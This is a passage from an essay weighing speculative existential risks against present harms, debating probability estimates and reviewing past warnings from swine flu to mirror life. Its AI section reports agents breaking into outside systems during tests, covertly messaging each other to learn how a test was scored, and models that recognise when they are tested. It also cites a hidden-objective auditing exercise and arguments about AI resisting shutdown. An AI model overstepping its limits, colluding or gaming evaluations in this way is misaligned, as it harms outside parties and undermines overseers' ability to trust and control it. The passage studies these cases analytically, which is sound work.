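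Hopes can crowd out other work too. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the American side of the Human Genome Project, imagined a 23-year-old in 2010 whose doctor would use a set of genetic tests to prescribe drugs against future heart disease. That medicine had not arrived by 2010, and King and colleagues report that critics have asked whether the money would have done more good in campaigns against smoking and obesity. Topics that aren't speculative can also take over a debate. King and colleagues cite the argument about the moral status of embryos, which left much less room for other questions about stem cells, such as whether women who donate eggs are exploited. So there is good evidence that attention is limited, but much less evidence that remote dangers are especially to blame for crowding out other concerns.

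Critics now often make the same complaint about AI. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the idea in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described immediate harms such as bias, or emphasised AI's benefits. The researchers compared how worried people were about different dangers.

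Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that people who read about extinction stop caring about discrimination.

But time and money are limited in a way that worry is not. A participant can report being very worried about both dangers, but a parliamentary committee that spends its only free afternoon on one has no time left for the other. The experiments also measured immediate reactions to headlines, whereas critics are usually concerned with how years of coverage affect the editors, funders and legislators who set priorities. Testing for that effect would be much harder, because researchers would have to follow budgets and hearings over time and estimate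 what would have happened without the talk of extinction.

Evidence of displacement wouldn't settle the matter either. Moving an official from a small problem to a large one is an improvement, so the complaint depends on a judgement about which danger matters more. Some measures help with both dangers. If companies have to report incidents involving their AI systems, regulators will learn about discrimination and about early signs of something worse.

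### Invented probabilities

Ranking a remote danger above a present one usually requires estimating a probability, and critics suspect that many of these estimates have no basis. Chappell and Thorstad have had the sharpest recent exchange on this, over how much the long future should count.

Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high. The argument draws on Ord and colleagues' point about argument failure. It resembles the earlier calculation with Thorstad's figures, where an unlikely future accounted for nearly all the value. Chappell writes that to show the expected stakes are low, someone would have to show that every high-stakes account is vanishingly unlikely, unless equally large stakes on the other side cancel them out.

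Thorstad called the arguments for the time of perils hypothesis inconclusive. Chappell, responding to Thorstad and others, argued that a claim can be inconclusive, or even improbable, and still dominate the expected value.

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, describes a "nontrivial probability gambit". A critic objects that a claim about the far future is implausible and has too little evidence. Instead of supplying evidence, the defender gives the claim a modest probability and points to the stakes. Thorstad also cites the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who imagines a discovery that would double the number of happy minds with each fixed addition of energy. Bentham's Bulldog would not bet on it, but thinks that even a 1 in a trillion chance would greatly raise the expected number of future people.

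Thorstad first replies that anyone can play this "naming game", as critics of Pascal's wager do when they name rival gods. He imagines a "time of carols", when everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols forever, and a "time of Carol", when a dictator named Carol tortures all living beings. The sensible answer is that both stories are wildly implausible, not to invent a benevolent Darryl and add up the totals. People therefore have to argue about plausibility after all.

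He also argues that very low probabilities are common. The probabilities of claims that exclude one another can't add up to more than 100%, so at most a hundred such claims can have a 1% chance each, but people can tell endless stories about the distant future. Thorstad would give the time of carols less than a 1 in 10^100 chance. The time of perils hypothesis is far less silly, but the version that yields enormous values combines several claims: that existential risk is now very high, that it will soon drop, that it will drop by a factor of 10,000 or more, and that it will then stay low for perhaps a million or a billion years. Neither a high nor a low estimate of the combined probability is correct by default. It is about 0.8% if each claim has a 30% chance given the ones before it, and 1 in 100 million if each has a 1% chance.

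Repeating the gambit is also expensive. Suppose that preventing extinction would be 10 billion times better than the best alternative if five doubtful assumptions all held, and that a defender gives each of them a 1% chance given the others:

10,000,000,000 × 0.01^5 = 1

This removes the whole advantage. After eight such assumptions, the chance that all of them hold is 1 in 10 quadrillion, which is small enough to ignore even under Monton's very low threshold. Thorstad points out that defenders use the gambit for philosophical doubts as well as empirical ones, for example when they say we should act on fanaticism if there is some chance it is correct. He thinks the case for the long future might survive one use of the gambit but probably not a dozen.

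This arithmetic is right only if every assumption has to hold. Chappell describes the high-stakes accounts as separate routes, any one of which is enough. If so, their chances add up instead of multiplying. In terms of the earlier comparison between a five-step story and a list of ten routes, the parts of the time of perils hypothesis are steps in one story, while the ways humanity might become safe, such as settling other planets or building better institutions, are more like a list. A fair estimate has to multiply the chances of steps and add those of alternative routes.

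A reader of Chappell's essay raised a different worry, that people who think a very long future has a real chance must be extremely confident that humanity will survive each later century. The reader withdrew it after noticing that the risk can fall gradually. Suppose the chance of extinction in the Nth century from now, for a humanity that has lasted that long, is 1/N from the second century onwards. The chance of surviving at least N centuries is then also 1/N, and the expected length of the future is:

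1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …

This sum has no limit, but it grows extremely slowly, reaching only about 17 centuries after a billion years. If each century is equally valuable, the total is astronomical only if the risk is much lower or falls faster. Either assumption again requires an argument.

### Who has to prove what?

In the discussion below Thorstad's essay, Chappell replied that his exception for stakes that cancel out already covered the many-gods objection. He finds the time of carols far less credible than the time of perils. That difference is reasonable because people generally want to survive and will try to reduce the danger, while nobody is working towards compulsory carols.

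On the burden of proof, Chappell argued that reasonable people start with different views about what is implausible, so Thorstad could not treat his own starting point as correct until someone argued extensively against it. To persuade each other, each side would have to offer reasons the other could accept. Chappell thought Thorstad seemed to assume that humans could not possibly settle other star systems within two thousand years, and called this a massive failure to allow for uncertainty about one's model. He also noted that a house fire is implausible in the everyday sense but still likely enough to insure against.

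Chappell shows that "this is probably false" is an incomplete objection to acting on a possibility. Thorstad would need to argue that the probability is negligible, not just that the evidence is inconclusive. Thorstad shows that large stakes are not themselves evidence, so Chappell's 1% needs support before anyone can use it in a real decision. Chappell largely accepts this. He says people may give a claim a vanishingly low probability if they sincerely think it warranted, and this is how he is inclined to dismiss Pascalian muggers.

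Anyone who wants others to rely on a figure, whether it is 1% or 1 in 10^100, therefore has to support it. If neither side can, the evidence supports only a wide range, and the methods for deciding without a trusted probability apply. The dispute has much less effect on the case for protecting people now alive, because that case does not depend on the long future.

### A politics of fear

The sociologist Frank Furedi worries about how this way of thinking affects public life. In *Precautionary Culture and the Rise of Possibilistic Risk Assessment* (2009), he argued that institutions had moved from asking how probable a harm is to asking what could possibly go wrong. He linked this shift to a growing belief that future dangers are unknowable. If people don't expect knowledge to help, they can base policy on the most dramatic possibility. Furedi examined the responses to terrorism and to the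 millennium bug, a fault that people feared would make computers fail at the start of 2000. He concluded that the precautionary response had mainly made people feel more insecure.

Lee Clarke, also a sociologist, defends "possibilistic" thinking. In *Worst Cases* (2006), he argued that people should consider the worst that could happen as well as the probabilities. His earlier book, *Mission Improbable* (1999), helps to explain why he distrusted official reassurance. It examines plans for cleaning up huge oil spills, evacuating part of Long Island after an accident at the Shoreham nuclear plant, and surviving a nuclear war. The organisations behind these plans had very little experience to show that they would work. Clarke called the plans "fantasy documents" because they did more to persuade the public that someone was in control than to prepare anybody for the event. Officials can therefore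 misuse low probabilities for political purposes, just as they can misuse frightening possibilities. Clarke also rejected the idea that officials must withhold bad news to prevent panic, since studies of real disasters find that people seldom panic and often help one another.

Furedi's criticism applies to arguments in which possibility replaces probability, as in Cheney's one percent doctrine. It has little force against a hospital that plans for its power supply and backup generator failing on the same night. Hoes and Gilardi's results lend him some support, because the headlines about catastrophe in their experiment made people more worried. But worry is harmful only if it exceeds the danger or leads to bad decisions, and the experiment measured neither.

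The two sociologists are easier to reconcile if we look at how a government responds to a frightening scenario. If it stores medicines against a disease that never comes, it has wasted some money. If it detains people or bans a field of research on equally weak evidence, it has harmed people who may have done nothing dangerous, and it has gained powers it may be slow to give back. Clarke's approach suits preparation, while Furedi's warning matters most when officials want to use a worst case to control people.

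### Useful and idle speculation

Philosophers of science have asked when scientists may speculate. In *Speculation* (2019), Peter Achinstein describes speculating, roughly, as introducing an assumption without knowing that there is evidence for it. He discusses three views. The strictest is that scientists should not speculate at all. A more moderate view is that they may speculate as long as they then test the idea. The most permissive, which he associates with Paul Feyerabend, encourages them to speculate freely even if they cannot test the result. Achinstein thinks none of these works as a general rule, because whether a speculation is reasonable depends on its purpose and on the reasons the speculator can give for it.

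One of his main examples is the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who in 1860 worked out how a gas would behave if it consisted of tiny, hard, colliding spheres. Maxwell could not show that gases were like this. He derived the surprising result that a gas should resist motion equally strongly whether it is dense or thin, and noted that the only experiment he knew of did not seem to confirm it. His own later experiments confirmed it. The speculation was useful from the beginning because Maxwell said how the gas was supposed to work and where he might be wrong.

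Adrian Currie makes purpose even more central in *Science & Speculation*. He objects that defining speculation by its lack of evidence gives no guidance on which speculations are productive. A hypothesis with almost no support may be worth having if it opens up a line of research, and scientists should judge it by how well it does this in their circumstances. By this standard, a disaster story succeeds if it leads to an experiment, even one that refutes it, but fails if someone uses it to justify a ban without doing the experiment.

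The two philosophers' accounts suggest four things to look for in an idea about existential risk: a stated mechanism, something that would count against the idea, a rival hypothesis, and research that could change the estimate. Neither philosopher offers a checklist for such risks.

| Speculation | Mechanism | What would count against it | Rival hypothesis | Useful research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
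| A mirror bacterium spreads unopposed | Other organisms' defences fail to recognise its molecules | Evidence that it could not feed itself outdoors | Substances in soil and water would poison it | Study how mirror molecules interact with immune cells and soil |
| An atomic bomb ignites the air | Fusing nitrogen nuclei heat their neighbours | The air loses energy faster than it gains it | The fireball cools and the reaction dies out | Measure how readily nitrogen fuses |
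| A dictator named Carol tortures everyone | None | Nothing specific | Any other story about the future | None |

A speculation can pass on paper and become idle because of how people defend it. Suppose someone suspects that an AI system is hiding a dangerous ability, and testers find no sign of one. If the person takes this as proof of how well the system hides things, no result could count against the suspicion. A better response is to find out how good the testers are. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to investigate it. Three of the teams discovered the objective. One exercise is far too little to establish a success rate, but suppose that testers really did catch 75% of hidden abilities and never raised a false alarm. Someone who began with a 20% suspicion should then respond to a clean result as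 follows:

(0.2 × 0.25) ÷ (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8) ≈ 6%

The suspicion is weaker but has not disappeared, and better tests would change it further.

How much speculation is acceptable also depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. An opinion piece from the Oxford Martin School proposes that the more people have to guess about a technology's features, the more they should keep to theory and avoid practical recommendations. That is sensible for most technologies, but for a catastrophic hazard it could delay every recommendation until it was too late to act. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (de Jong, 2025) is more flexible. It proposes that ethicists mostly examine the promises and assumptions about a technology while it is only an idea, and turn to its specific consequences as working versions appear. They can start on the consequences early if these could be catastrophic, but de Jong still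 wants some indication that the technology is feasible.

Her example is a quantum computer powerful enough to break the codes that protect much of the world's communication. When she wrote, nobody had built one or could say when someone would. But the mathematician Peter Shor had shown in 1994 how one could break widely used codes, and in 2024 the American standards agency NIST published replacements designed to resist it.

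## Have warnings of this kind turned out to be right?

If nobody ever builds a quantum computer that can break today's codes, the replacement codes will look like a costly response to a false alarm. Critics of precaution say false alarms are common. Defenders of precaution answer that governments have ignored correct warnings much more often than they have acted on false ones.

### Counting false alarms

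The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second volume of a collection about hazards such as asbestos, where people had early evidence of harm and did too little about it. The editors mostly chose cases in which the warnings were right, so the collection can't show how often warnings are right. They asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions while preparing the first volume (2001), but received none they thought suitable.

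In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner searched more systematically for false alarms. For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, they collected 88 cases that somebody had described as false alarms or over-regulation, most of them from a few books critical of regulation. They counted a case as a real false alarm only if a government had acted against the suspected risk, for example with a ban or a warning label, and later evidence had given scientists at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both criteria.

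| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| No government acted on the alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another one | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Hansen and Tickner conclude that the fear of false alarms is misplaced. A summary on PreventionWeb calls precaution "nearly always beneficial", which the figures do not support. If all 32 undecided risks turned out to be harmless, there could be as many as 36 false alarms, more than the number of real risks. The sample also consists of cases that critics had complained about, not of all the precautions governments took, so the four false alarms among its 88 cases do not show how often precautions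 prove unnecessary. The claim that the MMR vaccine causes autism was also a false warning, although no government restricted the vaccine because of it.

The verdicts are open to dispute. The review first appeared in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox (2007) objected in *Regulatory False Positives* that its criteria could classify even a nonexistent risk as real, for example by treating regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, which the US Food and Drug Administration considers generally safe. In an article on the Cambridge Network website, the Scientific Alliance complained that "high confidence" was a subjective judgement and that genetically modified crops did not belong among the undecided cases. It also said,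 wrongly, that the chapter left the MMR vaccine undecided. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

Despite these objections, the cases still show that the critics who supplied them were not a reliable guide when they were confident a warning was false. They had dismissed some dangers that were clearly real, including global warming and the destruction of the ozone layer. But those two are among the few cases on the list that could affect the whole planet. Most concern everyday products such as hair dye and provide little evidence about warnings of extinction.

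Of the four false alarms, the swine flu warning of 1976 is the most like a warning of global catastrophe. Twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey caught a new virus that resembled the deadly influenza of 1918, and one died. President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate all 200 million or so Americans. The pandemic never came, and officials stopped the programme after about 40 million people had been vaccinated, because the vaccine appeared to cause a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, in one person in every 100,000 to 200,000.

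Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew. Some rough arithmetic supports them. By mid-December, six of 107 reported patients with the syndrome had died. At the higher rate of one case per 100,000, vaccinating everyone would have caused about 110 deaths:

200,000,000 × 1/100,000 × 6/107 ≈ 112

The 1957 pandemic killed about 70,000 Americans. If the vaccine could have prevented every death in a similar pandemic, vaccinating everyone would have saved lives on balance as long as the chance of such a pandemic was above 0.16%. A better criticism is that the officials barely discussed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. One adviser had suggested this, but others thought it would then take too long to distribute.

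### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried that the altered bacteria might escape, settle in people's intestines and spread cancer. They could explain how this might happen but had no evidence that it would. Berg postponed the experiment, and in July 1974 he and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend some kinds of recombinant DNA research.

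About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume with precautions that matched its estimated danger, but that the riskiest experiments should wait. One precaution was to use weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health issued similar rules in 1976.

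The fear shrank because researchers tested it. They found that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was poor at colonising the human gut and lacked many of the traits needed to cause disease. In 1979, researchers at the National Institutes of Health reported that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus were far less infectious in mice than the virus itself. Officials had already begun to relax the rules, and over the next few years they removed most of them for ordinary experiments.

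These tests are important because, without them, the precautions could have explained the lack of an epidemic. But the tests did not show that all genetic engineering was safe. Biologists can now make some dangerous pathogens spread more easily, and the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibits federal funding for such work.

### Nuclear winter

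In 1982, the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks pointed out that the fires of a nuclear war would fill the air with smoke. The next year, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues estimated that the smoke from a large war could lower inland temperatures to between −15 and −25 °C. In a companion paper, Paul Ehrlich and colleagues wrote that human extinction could not be excluded, which is a much weaker claim than saying it was likely.

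The 1983 model treated the atmosphere as a single column of air, with no winds to bring warmth from the oceans. Models that included the winds and oceans soon gave much milder results, and by 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider considered the apocalyptic version very improbable. The fires that Iraqi troops set at Kuwait's oil wells in 1991 weakened the theory further. Sagan had warned that the smoke might disrupt farming across much of Asia, but it did not rise high enough, and the effects were regional.

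Concern increased again in 2007, when Alan Robock and colleagues used modern climate models. In their simulations, sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it above the rain clouds, so the cooling lasted about a decade. With 150 million tonnes of soot, the planet cooled by 7 to 8 °C. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine could kill more than 5 billion people after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than 2 billion after one between India and Pakistan.

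Those figures depend on how much soot the fires would produce and how high it would rise. In 2018 a team at Los Alamos simulated the fires from a war between India and Pakistan and found that little soot reached the upper atmosphere. Robock's group replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn. Researchers cannot run a city-scale experiment to settle the disagreement.

Mass famine from a nuclear winter therefore remains a real possibility, but the evidence that a nuclear winter would end humanity is much weaker. Even 5 billion deaths would leave about 3 billion survivors, and Xia's team found that countries such as Australia could still grow enough food. Mikhail Gorbachev later said the research had influenced him, and the world's nuclear arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. But the end of the Cold War would probably have led to large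 cuts anyway.

### Grey goo

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described tiny machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, the population would double 36 times in ten hours:

2^36 ≈ 69 billion

At that rate, the machines would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler pointed out that machines in a bottle of chemicals would run out of material long before then. He feared machines that could use almost anything as material and so might consume the living world. Bacteria show that small things can copy themselves, but nobody had a design for a machine that could do it outdoors.

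The idea reached a much larger audience in 2000, when the computer scientist Bill Joy called on people to give up such technologies. The same year, the Foresight Institute, which Drexler had co-founded, published guidelines that discouraged building machines that could copy themselves in the natural environment. Others doubted that Drexler's machines could work. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that no mechanical arm could handle single atoms with the necessary control.

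Drexler never accepted that objection, but he changed his mind about the danger. He and Chris Phoenix argued in a 2004 paper that manufacturing on this scale did not need machines that roamed freely and fed themselves. A fixed factory supplied with power and materials would be simpler and more efficient, and could not spread out of control. Someone would have to build grey goo on purpose, which would be very difficult. The paper did not rule out a deliberate attempt, but it made an accident much less plausible. Drexler told *Nature* that he wished he had never used the term "grey goo".

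The fear of grey goo, self-replicating machines that might multiply unopposed, faded because a better account of the technology showed that such machines were unnecessary, not because an experiment refuted it. Mirror bacteria raise a similar concern in some ways, since they too might multiply unopposed, but living cells already supply most of their design.

### Asteroid 2024 YR4

When astronomers discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024, they estimated that it was 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to destroy a city but not to threaten humanity. The probability of an impact peaked at 3.1% on 18 February 2025 and was below 0.01% within a week. The main response was to keep observing it. Under Cheney's one percent doctrine, governments would have had to treat the collision as certain in January, when the probability passed 1%.

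One miss does not show that the forecast was wrong. Even 100 misses in a row after 3.1% forecasts would not be conclusive, because they would happen about 4% of the time if every forecast were correct:

(1 − 0.031)^100 ≈ 4%

Astronomers have stronger evidence from smaller objects. In October 2008 they calculated that 2008 TC3, an asteroid a few metres across, would enter the atmosphere over northern Sudan in less than a day. It did, and searchers later found pieces of it in the desert.

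### Mirror life

According to Ireland's *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (2026), scientists first warned against making mirror organisms in 1992. The warning had little effect. The Congressional Research Service reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded two grants, worth nearly $4 million, for a project that aimed to build mirror cells and "safely deploy" them.

The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* describes how enthusiasm faded once synthetic biologists discussed their goal with scientists in other fields. One question was what a mirror bacterium would eat, since most natural nutrients would have the wrong handedness. Deepa Agashe, a microbiologist in India, points to photoautotrophs, bacteria that make their own food from light and carbon dioxide. Neither has a handedness, so a mirror version might not need mirror nutrients.

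In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists (*Alerte à la biologie miroir*, CNRS Le journal) published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*. Some had hoped to create mirror life themselves. According to slides from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, the group recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, given present understanding, but that work on mirror molecules for medicines and on ordinary synthetic cells continue.

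In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that continued progress could make it cheaper and easier to create. In July the U.S. Government added the creation of mirror organisms to the research it will not fund. Institutions that receive no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar rules, and the policy says that private research may need further legislation.

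In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) argue that mirror life has to be prevented before the first organism exists, because containment may become impossible as soon as an experiment succeeds. They expect few reliable warning signs, so they think a policy that adapts as evidence arrives would offer little protection. They want the United States to promise not to make mirror life even if it suspects that another country is trying. In *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, Nield (November 2026) reported a possible way to detect mirror life. This might help people respond to an escape, but it would detect an organism only after somebody had made it.

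The warning about mirror bacteria has gained support even though nobody has observed the harm. Ireland reports no known attempt to build a mirror organism. If everyone keeps to a ban, nobody may ever learn whether a mirror bacterium would have been as dangerous as feared.

### AI agents that go beyond their instructions

The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people should make sure the purpose they give a machine is the one they want. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a capable enough system would have reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off, because both would help it achieve whatever goal it had. These arguments were theoretical, and for many years critics could reply that no AI system had done this outside an artificial experiment. AI companies responded by testing their systems for dangerous behaviour in environments meant to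 be closed.

In July 2026, two such tests affected outside targets. In one, AI agents made by OpenAI broke into another company's systems during a test of their hacking abilities. The independent evaluator METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with each other had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seem to have joined mainly to find out how the test was scored.

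In the other case, an Anthropic model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. When the institute's researchers repeated the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. When asked separately, it often said such an attack would be harmful. Newer models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so they might behave differently outside tests.

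These incidents affected real targets, so they partly fill a gap that Uuk and colleagues found in the evidence on loss of control. They are strong evidence that capable agents can take harmful steps nobody asked for, and can work together on them, but much weaker evidence about extinction. The agents appear to have been pursuing a test result, not lasting power, and neither incident showed that they could defeat a determined effort to stop them. The British test also ran with the model's safeguards against hacking switched off.

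How much the incidents should change someone's estimate depends on how surprising they would be if AI were not heading for catastrophe. Suppose someone gives catastrophe a 10% chance, and thinks that such incidents were 90% likely if it is coming and 60% likely if it isn't, because careless training could also cause them:

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14%

The estimate rises a little. It would rise more for someone who had thought that only agents with a much deeper fault would behave this way.

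### Why the record is hard to read

All six hazards are famous, so the warnings about them may not be typical. A fair test would start from a list of warnings compiled before anyone knew the outcomes. Hindsight also makes a false alarm look more foolish than it was, as the swine flu case shows.

A warning that leads people to prevent a disaster can look like a false alarm. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators would damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed to limit the gases in 1987, and the worst predicted damage never happened. Scientists know the danger was real because they measured damage already under way. It is less clear how much of the work on the millennium bug was needed. Programmers fixed many faults, but countries that had spent little on repairs also had few serious problems, which suggests that some of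 the spending was unnecessary. If a precaution against an extinction risk covers the whole world, nobody can compare countries that took it with countries that didn't.

The record of extinction warnings has a further defect, which is that nobody would be left to record a correct one. Suppose humanity faces ten separate hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction. The chance of surviving them all is:

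0.9^10 ≈ 35%

If humanity faced ten independent hazards, each with a 10% chance of causing extinction, it would survive all ten about 35% of the time, and the survivors would count ten false alarms. If each hazard had only a 0.1% chance, humanity would survive all ten about 99% of the time. Survival is therefore some evidence for the lower figure, but it favours it by less than three to one. The selection effect that Tegmark and Bostrom described weakens even that evidence, because anyone alive to look back will find that every past prediction of the end of the world was wrong, however high the risk was.

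### Why some worries faded and others grew

The worries that faded depended on a step that people could check without running the risk. Researchers could give altered bacteria to mice, engineers could ask whether a factory needed free-living machines, and astronomers could take another picture of the sky. Physicists similarly checked the worry about atmospheric ignition by measuring how readily nitrogen fuses. Each check produced evidence against the worry.

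Scientists checked the case for concern about mirror life in the same way, and much of what they found strengthened it. AI systems gained abilities that the theory had only assumed, and then showed some of the behaviour it predicted. The case for nuclear winter has both strengthened and weakened over time, because researchers have improved the climate models a great deal but still disagree about the fires a nuclear war would cause.

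The reputation of the people who gave a warning was a poor guide to whether it was right. Several leading molecular biologists signed the 1974 letter, and Sagan was wrong about Kuwait after helping to raise a concern about nuclear war that researchers still take seriously. Changes of mind that went against people's own interests or earlier statements were more informative. Drexler withdrew most of his fear of grey goo, and the biologists who had wanted to build mirror cells also changed their minds.

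A worry can also grow because it attracts money and publicity, so it matters whether new evidence concerns the step that was in doubt. The AI incidents are evidence about whether agents will exceed their instructions, but they provide almost none about whether agents could overpower humanity. The trend can reverse, as it did for genetic engineering. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and MIT, and anyone listing growing dangers that year would have had good reason to put genetic engineering near the top.
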